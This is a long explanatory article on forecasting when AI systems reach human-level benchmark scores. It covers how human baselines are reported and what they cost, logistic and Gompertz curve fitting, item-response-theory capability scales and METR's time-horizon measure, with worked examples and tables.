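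The result did show that the best systems, after training on these tasks, had caught up with the measured human average. But Microsoft itself wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence" in language understanding, because people can apply what they learned on one task to a new one with little or no demonstration. The audit found no real evidence that the models of 2023 were better than people at language, or that people were still better than the models.

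### What testers should report, and what it costs

Two published standards list what a reader should be able to find. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for benchmark makers and applies them to 24 existing benchmarks. Under these criteria, a benchmark should report the human score, the score from guessing, the lowest and highest values its measure can take, and the statistical significance of its results. Most of the 24 did not report statistical significance.

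*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers the reports that AI developers publish about their models, and its rules for human baselines are more detailed. At a minimum, developers must state how many people took the test, their qualifications, their score, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also state how the testers recruited and motivated people, give a measure of uncertainty, and report how much time a typical question actually took. All of this must appear in the developer's own report, even if someone else tested the people.

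For image tests, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like. Where small details matter, testers should allow zooming or say that the screen limited the score.

The main objection to demanding better baselines is that they cost too much. STREAM accepts high cost as a valid reason for having no human baseline if the developer explains it and offers some other point of comparison. The strength of the objection depends on who takes the test. The table below estimates the wages for measuring a human score of about 90%. The crowd-worker column assumes five workers per item, a minute per answer and SuperGLUE's $23.75 an hour. The expert column assumes one expert per item, 7.5 minutes per answer and $200 an hour, figures from a sample report that STREAM offers as a model.

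| Items | 95% interval | Shift in crossing date at 10 points a year | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 7 months | $200 | $2,500 |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 3.5 months | $790 | $10,000 |
| 900 | ±2.0 points | 2.4 months | $1,780 | $22,500 |
| 3,600 | ±1.0 point | 1.2 months | $7,130 | $90,000 |

Recruitment, practice sessions and the testers' own time add to the cost, but the objection is still weak for tests that ordinary people can take. On these assumptions, raising BoolQ's human sample from 100 items to 900 would have cost about $1,600 in wages and cut the sampling error by two thirds.

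Expert baselines are expensive, particularly because they need enough experts to average out individual differences. In STREAM's sample report, 15 specialists get up to eight hours each, at a total cost of up to $24,000 before bonuses. Their average score, invented for the example, is 62%, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Halving that interval would take around 60 specialists and $96,000, if that many would agree to take part.

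The cost is highest for tests made of long projects. If two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, and each attempt takes 32 hours, the total is 3,200 hours of work. That costs $640,000 at $200 an hour, and over a million dollars at slightly more than $300. If the specialists completed half the tasks, the 95% interval would still extend at least 10 points on either side of their score. Organising such a test also takes months, and new models may pass the threshold before anyone has measured it.

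Cost is a fair reason for using a small expert baseline, or for having none on very long tasks. But cost doesn't explain why only one of 101 image benchmarks states a time limit, since a tester who has already paid people to take the test can report the limit in a sentence.

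## Fitting a curve and reading off the date

Once a forecaster has a threshold and a rough idea of its possible error, they can estimate a date by fitting a curve to AI scores and finding when it reaches the threshold. The arithmetic takes minutes, but several curves usually fit the same scores about equally well, and they can reach the threshold years apart.

### Which scores to keep

A crossing date depends only on the best AI system of its day, so forecasters usually drop every model that scored below an earlier one. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) kept a model only if no earlier model scored higher. If four models score 40%, 35%, 52% and 50% in order of release, only the first and third remain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise extrapolates only from models that were the best when they came out. Companies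 keep releasing small, cheap models, and including those would make progress at the top look slower than it is.

This rule leaves few points, and record scores are more likely than ordinary ones to be partly due to luck. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on single records by fitting the 98th percentile, the score that only about 2% of models with similar training compute exceed. But they had data on about 7,000 models, and a forecaster with eight record scores can't do the same.

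The scores should also come from the same version of the test, run with the same set-up. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. It solved about 33%. The best public entry using the same model solved 62.2% because its set-up was more elaborate. A forecaster who switched from one kind of result to the other partway through the series would see a jump of 29 points with no change in the model. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the two separately, and predicted that scores would reach 90% in January 2028 with the simple set-up and in March 2026 with the best public ones.

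A revised test can cause a similar illusion. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and the new version of its tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so the same systems would appear to improve about 20% faster on the new version.

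### What to put on the horizontal axis

The simplest variable to plot scores against is the model's release date. Every public model has one, and the curve then gives the forecast directly as a date. But a trend over time combines everything that improves models, from larger training runs to better methods, and it holds only while these together keep improving models at the same pace.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is closer to a cause of higher scores than the release date is. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies it by the same amount. The fitted curve then gives the amount of compute at which a model would saturate the benchmark, so the forecaster also has to predict when somebody will train a model with that much compute. Companies have also stopped publishing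 the figures. In Costa's sample, compute estimates were missing for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026.

The third choice is prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that models with the same loss tend to get similar test scores even if their sizes differ. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), this holds as long as the models were trained on the same data. Loss is therefore more useful to a company forecasting its own next model than to an outsider comparing models from different companies.

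Pimpale and colleagues compared release dates and compute as predictors of benchmark scores by backtesting, which means fitting a curve to older models and checking its predictions against newer ones. On six benchmarks, the typical error for record-setting models was 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release dates and 11.9 points when they used compute. That difference means little, because few models set records and some of the test periods lasted only two months. The error fell to 8.2 points when they used the release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark score. The release date is the sensible default for an outsider who wants a crossing date.

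### A straight line and a logistic curve

A straight line has the formula

S(t) = S₀ + m × t

where S₀ is the score now, m is the gain per year and t is the number of years from now. It reaches a threshold T after

t = (T − S₀) / m

years. A line is easy to fit, but if it rises for long enough it passes 100%, which no score can do.

A logistic curve avoids this by rising slowly, then fast, then slowly towards an upper limit L:

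S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the time at which the score is half of L, where the curve is steepest, and k sets how fast it rises. Solving for the threshold gives

t = t₀ + ln(T / (L − T)) / k

which has no solution if T is equal to L or higher. To fit the curve, the forecaster converts each score S to ln(S / (L − S)). On a logistic curve this quantity rises by exactly k every year, so the problem turns back into fitting a straight line.

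Suppose the best score was 40% a year ago and is 60% now. A straight line through these two scores rises 20 points a year, so it reaches 70% in 10/20 = 0.5 years and 90% in 30/20 = 1.5 years.

For a logistic curve with L = 100%, the two scores convert to ln(40/60) = −0.405 and ln(60/40) = 0.405, so k is 0.811. The curve passed 50% half a year ago, so t₀ is −0.5. It reaches 70% after −0.5 + ln(70/30)/0.811 = 0.54 years and 90% after −0.5 + ln(90/10)/0.811 = 2.2 years. With L = 90%, k is 0.916 and t₀ is −0.76, so the curve reaches 70% after 0.61 years and approaches 90% but never reaches it.

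The table adds two more limits and a Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve, which levels off more gradually than a logistic one.

| Curve through 40% and 60% | Reaches 70% in | Reaches 90% in |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.50 years | 1.5 years |
| Logistic, L = 100% | 0.54 years | 2.2 years |
| Logistic, L = 95% | 0.57 years | 2.7 years |
| Logistic, L = 91% | 0.60 years | 4.3 years |
| Logistic, L = 90% | 0.61 years | never |
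| Gompertz, L = 100% | 0.61 years | 2.7 years |

All six curves reach 70% within about six weeks of each other. For 90%, the forecasts range from a year and a half to never. The choice of curve and limit therefore affects the date much more near the top of the range than near the middle.

Waiting a year for more data would usually not help much. The logistic curves with limits of 95% and 91% reach 90% about a year and a half apart, but a year from now they would still be at 76% and 75%, and few tests are precise enough to detect that difference.

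The date when AI passes the human score is worth forecasting separately from the date of saturation, because it can be easier to predict. If people score 70% and the ceiling is 95%, two years of results can give a usable date for passing the human score but almost no idea of when AI will saturate the benchmark. On a test like SuperGLUE, where people score close to the maximum, both dates are hard to forecast.

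### How an error in the threshold moves the date

The earlier conversions of a wrong human score into months assumed a fixed rate of progress, such as 10 points a year. A fitted curve supplies the actual rate. Over a short stretch any smooth curve is nearly straight, so the rate to divide by is the slope at the crossing:

date error ≈ threshold error / slope

A straight line has the same slope everywhere. The slope of a logistic curve at score S is

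slope = k × S × (1 − S/L)

which is greatest at half of L and shrinks to zero at L. The table shows what a 3-point error in the threshold does in the worked example.

| Curve | Slope at 70% | Date error | Slope at 90% | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 points a year | 1.8 months | 20 points a year | 1.8 months |
| Logistic, L = 100% | 17 points a year | 2.1 months | 7.3 points a year | 4.9 months |
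| Logistic, L = 95% | 15.8 points a year | 2.3 months | 4.1 points a year | 8.9 months |

Near the top of the curve, S/L is close to 1, so the slope is roughly k times the remaining distance to L. Halving that distance roughly halves the slope, which about doubles the error in the date.

The error also becomes lopsided near the curve's upper limit, because the curve keeps flattening. On the logistic curve with a limit of 95%, lowering the threshold from 90% to 87% makes the crossing 7 months earlier, but raising it to 93% makes the crossing 13 months later. An interval around a late crossing should therefore extend further after the estimated date than before it.

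### When several curves fit

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted different curves to record scores on five tests up to December 2025 to see which the data favoured. He compared the fits by AIC, a measure that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, and statisticians usually treat a gap of less than about two as too small to choose between curves. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval is the set of programming problems used to test Codex.

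| Test | Record scores | AIC, line | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | Limit of the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 43.5 | 44.3 | 45.0 | none (line) |
| MATH | 9 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 44.8 | none (line) |
| HumanEval | 10 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 29.6 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 92% |

The line and the S-shaped curves perform clearly differently only on MATH and GPQA Diamond, where the line does better on one and the S-shaped curves do better on the other. The logistic and Gompertz curves perform almost equally well on every test, although in the worked example their predicted dates for reaching 90% were half a year apart.

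The fitted limits are no more reliable. The fit for HumanEval gives a limit of 104%, which no model can score. The fit for GPQA Diamond gives 92%, the score that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so anyone who took that limit literally would have expected no further progress. It is safer to set L by checking the answer key than to fit it to seven or eight data points.

METR's time horizon has no known maximum, unlike a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100%, so choosing a curve for it is even harder. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same 15 leading models and put its steepest point in June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. They also built a more detailed model with separate S-curves for basic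 ability and reasoning. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fall far below it.

Ge and colleagues meant this as a warning that the data could support either curve, and they still considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their S-curve came much closer to the measured horizons than METR's exponential did, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so comparing the two on the horizons themselves is biased towards the S-curve.

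A better test is how well each curve predicts scores that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared curves this way and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including METR's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the models it measured during 2025 had kept to the historical rate. Both results are evidence against a slowdown in mid-2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that it is "technically true" that all exponentials eventually flatten into S-curves, but a forecaster cannot use that fact to predict when a trend will flatten.

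### Attaching an interval

A single date doesn't show how much the forecast depends on a few scores. Suppose each score in the worked example could be off by two points. The logistic curve with a limit of 100% would reach 90% in 2.9 years if the true scores were 42% and 58%, but in 1.7 years if they were 38% and 62%.

With more than two scores, forecasters often use bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of points at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, fits the curve again and records the crossing date. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the dates form the interval. The computer can also draw a new threshold from the human score's interval in each round, so that the result includes error in both the curve and the human score.

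Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 rounds to make forecasts for three tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The first two forecasts in the table assume the best public set-ups, and the 90% threshold is an arbitrary mark of strong performance. Only the third threshold is a human baseline. It is a score of 1 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, and it matches the experts' performance.

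| Threshold | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Every interval extends further after the forecast date than before it, as expected for a curve that flattens. The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, largely because METR supplied scores for only eight leading models.

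Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Bootstrapping resamples the points but keeps the same type of curve and the same limit, L, which for RE-Bench was an assumed maximum of 1.67. It also can't account for a new way of building models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that models trained to reason at length might improve faster than forecast. A forecaster can capture some of this extra uncertainty by repeating the calculation with a straight line and with two or three values of L, then reporting the earliest and latest dates.

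### Finnveden's projection from GPT-3

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), published soon after GPT-3, was one of the first careful attempts to extrapolate language model scores. OpenAI had released test results for eight versions of GPT-3, from very small to full size, and Finnveden used them to estimate how much more compute a model would need to approach the maximum score on those tests.

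He began by putting the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Finnveden rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0% and the maximum as 100%. If guessing gets 25% and the maximum is 85%, a raw score of 55% becomes 50%. For tests with a human score, he assumed a maximum about 5% above it. He then averaged the results within each of 11 categories and gave every category equal weight. A plain average over all the tests would have given too much weight to ten arithmetic tests on which GPT-3 had suddenly improved.

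Next he plotted these scores against the logarithm of each version's loss. He used loss rather than model size because OpenAI had trained all eight versions on the same 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. That was far more text than the small versions needed, so they were unusually good for their size, and a trend against size would have understated how much larger models gain. He took the logarithm because loss falls as a power of compute, so the logarithm of loss plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line.

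The third step was to convert loss into compute. Earlier OpenAI research had produced a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D. Finnveden found the combination of N and D that reaches each loss with the least compute, calculated as 6 × N × D because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

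Finally, he fitted straight lines and S-curves running from 0% to 100%. He expected the lines to reach scores above 90% too early. He preferred the S-curves as a middle guess, though he thought their forecasts were more likely to be too late than too early.

Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and that 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a million-fold increase would come about seven and a half years after a thousandfold one.

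The conversion to compute adds its own error. Finnveden found that a second published set of constants for the same scaling law would raise his estimates by a factor of two to five. That error is much smaller than the gap between a thousand and a million, much of which comes from forecasting the top of the scale.

Even a forecast of when AI will reach the human score has this problem, because of how he set the maximum. If people score 80% on a test where guessing gets 25%, his rule sets the maximum at 84%, which puts the human score at 55/59, or 93%, on the normalised scale. He expected lines to run too fast in that range. Epoch AI, which rescales scores in a similar way for its index of AI capabilities, now sets the maximum from known errors in a test's answers.

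### Epoch AI's test of the method

Finnveden had eight models from one company and no later results to check his curves against. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) applied a similar method to 36 models from 11 families, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. It used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, then expressed that loss as "scaled compute", the least compute needed to reach it. This makes models comparable even if some had an inefficient mix of model size and training data.

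Epoch AI fitted S-curves to the average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied tasks chosen because earlier models did badly on them. To test the fits, it hid the results of the models with the most compute and predicted them from the rest. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew as the gap in compute widened.

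At one doubling every nine months, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. An error of 6 points over that time is small enough for forecasting a threshold in the middle of the range. It shifts the date by less than four months if scores are rising by 20 points a year when they cross the threshold, but by about ten months if they are rising by only 7 points a year, as they might near the top of the range.

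The study also projected that, if the trend continued, models would pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is about eight times the first. If scaled compute doubles every nine months, that is a gap of a little over two years, so an estimate that looks fairly precise in FLOP can still leave the date uncertain.

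### Averages are easier to predict than single tests

Epoch AI predicted scores on individual tasks less accurately than averages. Its predictions were within 10% for more than half of the tasks, but some of the errors were far larger. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* had drawn a bleaker conclusion from single tasks. It found that how much Google's PaLM models improved on a task between 8 and 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in how much they improved between 62 and 540 billion.

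That result is weaker evidence against S-curves than it seems, because successive gains could be almost unrelated even if every task followed one perfectly. Scores that have just risen quickly on one task may be about to level off, while scores that have barely moved on another may be about to rise quickly. Comparing two gains also uses only three models, and Epoch AI found a clearer pattern with a longer series.

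Recent studies still disagree about single tests. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, went up and down, or got worse. The set-up also mattered, as a test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one laboratory's results but not in another's.

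Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. They trained their own models, at Apple, and predicted scores on 12 tests directly from compute with the formula

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the score after subtracting the effect of guessing, C is the compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each test. This is a Gompertz curve with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used for fitting, the average error was 2 points. The worst was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

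The difference probably arises because Krajewski and colleagues used one recipe and kept the ratio of data to model size fixed, whereas someone forecasting the next record has to compare models from rival companies that keep changing their methods.

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly such changes make a curve out of date. They fitted S-curves relating compute to the scores of openly available models, with each curve meant to sit above 98% of models, then checked the curves against models from the following three months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve at the same compute, so a compute-based forecast of when models will reach a given mathematics score would tend to be too late. The stable results only modestly support forecasting, because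 Zhang and colleagues left out new models with more compute than the curve had covered.

### Tests on which models still score near zero

Extrapolating a trend is unreliable until models have made some progress on the benchmark. Suppose the best model solved one of 100 problems last year and two this year. A straight line through those scores reaches 70% in 68 years, while a logistic curve with a limit of 100% reaches it in 6.7. If the model had solved three problems this year, the forecasts would be 34 and 3.9 years. One more solved problem cuts the forecast roughly in half, and the choice of curve changes it about tenfold.

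Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes this a general objection to extrapolation. He points out that a straight line through today's scores on tasks such as robotics might put success decades or even centuries away, but AI has repeatedly gained abilities that earlier trends did not indicate. For example, a 2016 magazine article listed what AI could do then and mentioned neither programming nor mathematics.

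Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible with a limited amount of computation. He thinks AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers have already spent perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP, and his upper bound for the compute evolution used is 10⁴⁵. He assumes that the compute needed to discover such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the two. Another thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen orders of magnitude, a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for doubts about the model, but thinks the result is too low because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

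The objection is sound, but it only limits where trends are useful. Erdil himself considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at a minimal level. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion from its backtests. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to scores at least 5 points above chance, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a simple law linking compute to accuracy that works once models score above chance on a task. Reasoning from the brain doesn't replace such a curve, because it gives no date for reaching 70% on a particular test.

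When scores on a test are still near zero, a forecaster can publish a very wide interval or wait until the best model is clearly above chance. Waiting gives a better forecast but less warning, especially if scores rise as fast as they did on Humanity's Last Exam.

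## Placing people and models on one scale across many tests

Models often take only a year or two to pass through the range of scores where a forecaster can fit a useful curve. Outside that range, even large differences in ability don't show up in the scores. GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older set of pronoun puzzles. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives these examples, combines many tests into one scale so that the trend continues when a single test saturates. The scale can in principle include people too, which would give a forecaster one human threshold for many tests.

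### How overlapping tests form one scale

The method comes from education, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Statisticians call it item response theory. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every test together, using the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

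Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the harder test and 88% on the easier one. Since ln(88/12) is about 2, the harder test must be 2 units more difficult. Model B took only the harder test and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above A. The equation predicts that B would get 95% on the easier test.

The Rosetta paper did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so the paper set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

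The fit does not use release dates, yet the best models improved fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When the trend is fitted as a line with one bend, the pace increased from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards.

Epoch AI maintains an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same equation in different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slopes help explain why single tests saturate so fast. A model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test of the same difficulty with a shallower slope. The best models gained 20 points in the roughly 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At that pace, they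 would go from 20% to 80% in about nine months on ARC-AGI and two years on WeirdML.

Giving each model a single number is a simplification, but it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explains 81% of the variation in scores on average. Claude models tend to do better than it predicts on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The fit also tends to overestimate a test's difficulty when almost every model fails it, which makes it less reliable for the newest benchmarks.

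### Entering groups of people as if they were models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the method in 2026 by adding groups of people to the data as if they were models. It entered published human scores, such as the experts' 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, and estimated each group's capability from the fit.

| Group | Estimated capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
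| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Almost reached when the lab published |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The forecast extends a straight line through the top three models at each date, and its 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028. The strongest model in the lab's data was GPT-5, at 2.81 on the lab's version of the scale. Models would have to gain about 0.8 units a year to reach 4.53 by October 2027. They would reach it in autumn 2028 at the Rosetta paper's long-run rate of 0.55 units a year, or in early 2028 at the paper's faster rate since April 2024.

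An interval of ten months is too narrow, because the top performers' position on the scale is very uncertain. Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers have two, a leading player's 90% on GeoBench and the Olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH. The medallist's 20 problems covered all difficulty levels, but the lab entered the result as a score on the hardest level, which probably makes the group look too capable. If this were the group's only score and the slope were 1, one more wrong answer from the medallist would have lowered the group's estimated capability by 0.46 units, which is about ten months of progress at the long-run rate and as much as the whole interval.

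The committee's position on the scale is no better supported. It rests on two scores. One is the share of FrontierMath competition problems that at least one team solved, which was 35%. The other, from a finance test, is how often experts agreed with each other.

### Why average people came out above experts

The order of the groups looks sensible only because the lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. These 8 are easy for people but have historically been hard for models, as with many tests of common sense. When the lab included all 38, the average human came out above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Because the lab kept the benchmarks on which human and AI difficulty roughly agree, the sensible order is not independent evidence that one scale suits both.

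The inversion follows from the equation, which assigns each test a single difficulty for everyone. A test-taker with a higher capability should therefore score higher on every test. Nearly all the test-takers are models, so "difficulty" in practice means difficulty for AI.

Suppose models do worse on a common-sense test than on a science test, so the fitted difficulties are 3 and 2, both with a slope of 1. Average people score 84% on the common-sense test, which puts them at 3 + ln(84/16) = 4.66. Experts score 81% on the science test, which puts them at 2 + ln(81/19) = 3.45. The equation therefore ranks average people above experts. It also predicts that average people would score 93% on the science test, when they would do little better than guessing. If they have not taken that test, the data contain no score that would expose the error.

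The lab attributes the ranking to missing data. When it filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, who still ranked too high. More data would probably fix the ranking, but it can't make the equation fit. If average people took the science test and scored 25%, that result alone would put them at 0.90. A score halfway between 0.90 and 4.66 predicts 45% on the common-sense test and 69% on the science test. Both predictions are badly wrong, and they wrongly have people doing better on the science test.

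A separate scale for each skill would avoid the contradiction but would require many more human scores. With a single scale, a forecaster can make a rough claim about technical tests but not about people's abilities in general.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete a task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. Models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

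chance of success = σ(a + b × log₂ t)

Here, t is the task's length in minutes, a sets the success rate on one-minute tasks, and b is negative because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is then 2^(−a/b) minutes. For GPT-5, a is about 4.1 and b is about −0.58. The horizon is 137 minutes when calculated from METR's unrounded figures.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the time-horizon method is also item response theory, with a task's difficulty tied to how long it takes people. A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index value, but it covers only tasks that people have timed, whereas the Epoch index can combine almost any benchmarks.

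Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing for a curved relation between time and difficulty. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that difficulty could level off or rise steeply again among longer tasks.

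Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting them raises models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 47% error moves the date for reaching a given horizon by only two months.

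The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours, according to METR's task list and its note on uncertainty (METR, 2026). METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable with this set, so its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when the work called for judgement. For example, models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

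### Converting one scale into the other

The Rosetta paper found a close relation between its capability scores and METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 about three hours, not far from the measured 2.3. The formula also allows a rough check on whether newer models have overtaken the lab's human groups. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is its 50% horizon, 40 hours corresponds to a capability of about 3.35, which is above the committee of experts at 2.97 but well below the top performer at 4.53. If the horizon were off by a factor of two, the result would change by only 0.19. The larger uncertainty is that the formula is based on horizons of a few hours at most and may not hold at 40.

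The formula describes a relation found among models. It fails for people because a person and a model with the same index score have different skills. It would give the average human a time horizon of five seconds, the skilled generalist three minutes, and the top performer about a year and a half of full-time work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such conversions also exaggerate what models do in real work. At 80% success, horizons estimated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

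### Human reliability as the threshold

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a time horizon set at a fixed success rate doesn't show when AI matches them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the threshold should be the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50% or 80%. METR's human testers succeed on about 22% of 16-hour tasks, according to a curve fitted to their results. If the curve holds for longer tasks, they would succeed on 3% of month-long ones, and AI would have to do far better than people to reach 50%.

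The proposed measure is the task length at which the model's curve crosses the human one:

crossing length = 2^((a_h − a) / (b − b_h)) minutes

where a_h and b_h describe the human curve and are about 2.55 and −0.39. GPT-5's curve crosses it at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

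The main objection is that the testers were a weak standard of comparison. METR doubts that they had enough incentive to finish long tasks, and says in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) that they often failed for irrelevant reasons. The post therefore repeats its projection for hypothetical testers who succeed more often than the real ones on long tasks but equally often on one-minute tasks. The two middle columns of the table show the post's formulas applied to the same three groups.

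| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Human success on 40-hour tasks | GPT-5 more reliable up to | Projected date for AI to be more reliable at every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (measured testers) | 14% | 4.5 hours | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 42% | 28 minutes | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 77% | 10 minutes | 16 April 2027 |

Better-motivated testers would greatly change how GPT-5 compares with people, and they also matter for the newest models. If GPT-6 Astra succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks, it easily beats the measured testers and narrowly beats the 50% group, but it is far behind the 80% group. Nobody knows which group is closest to a well-paid professional, because such people haven't been tested on enough long tasks.

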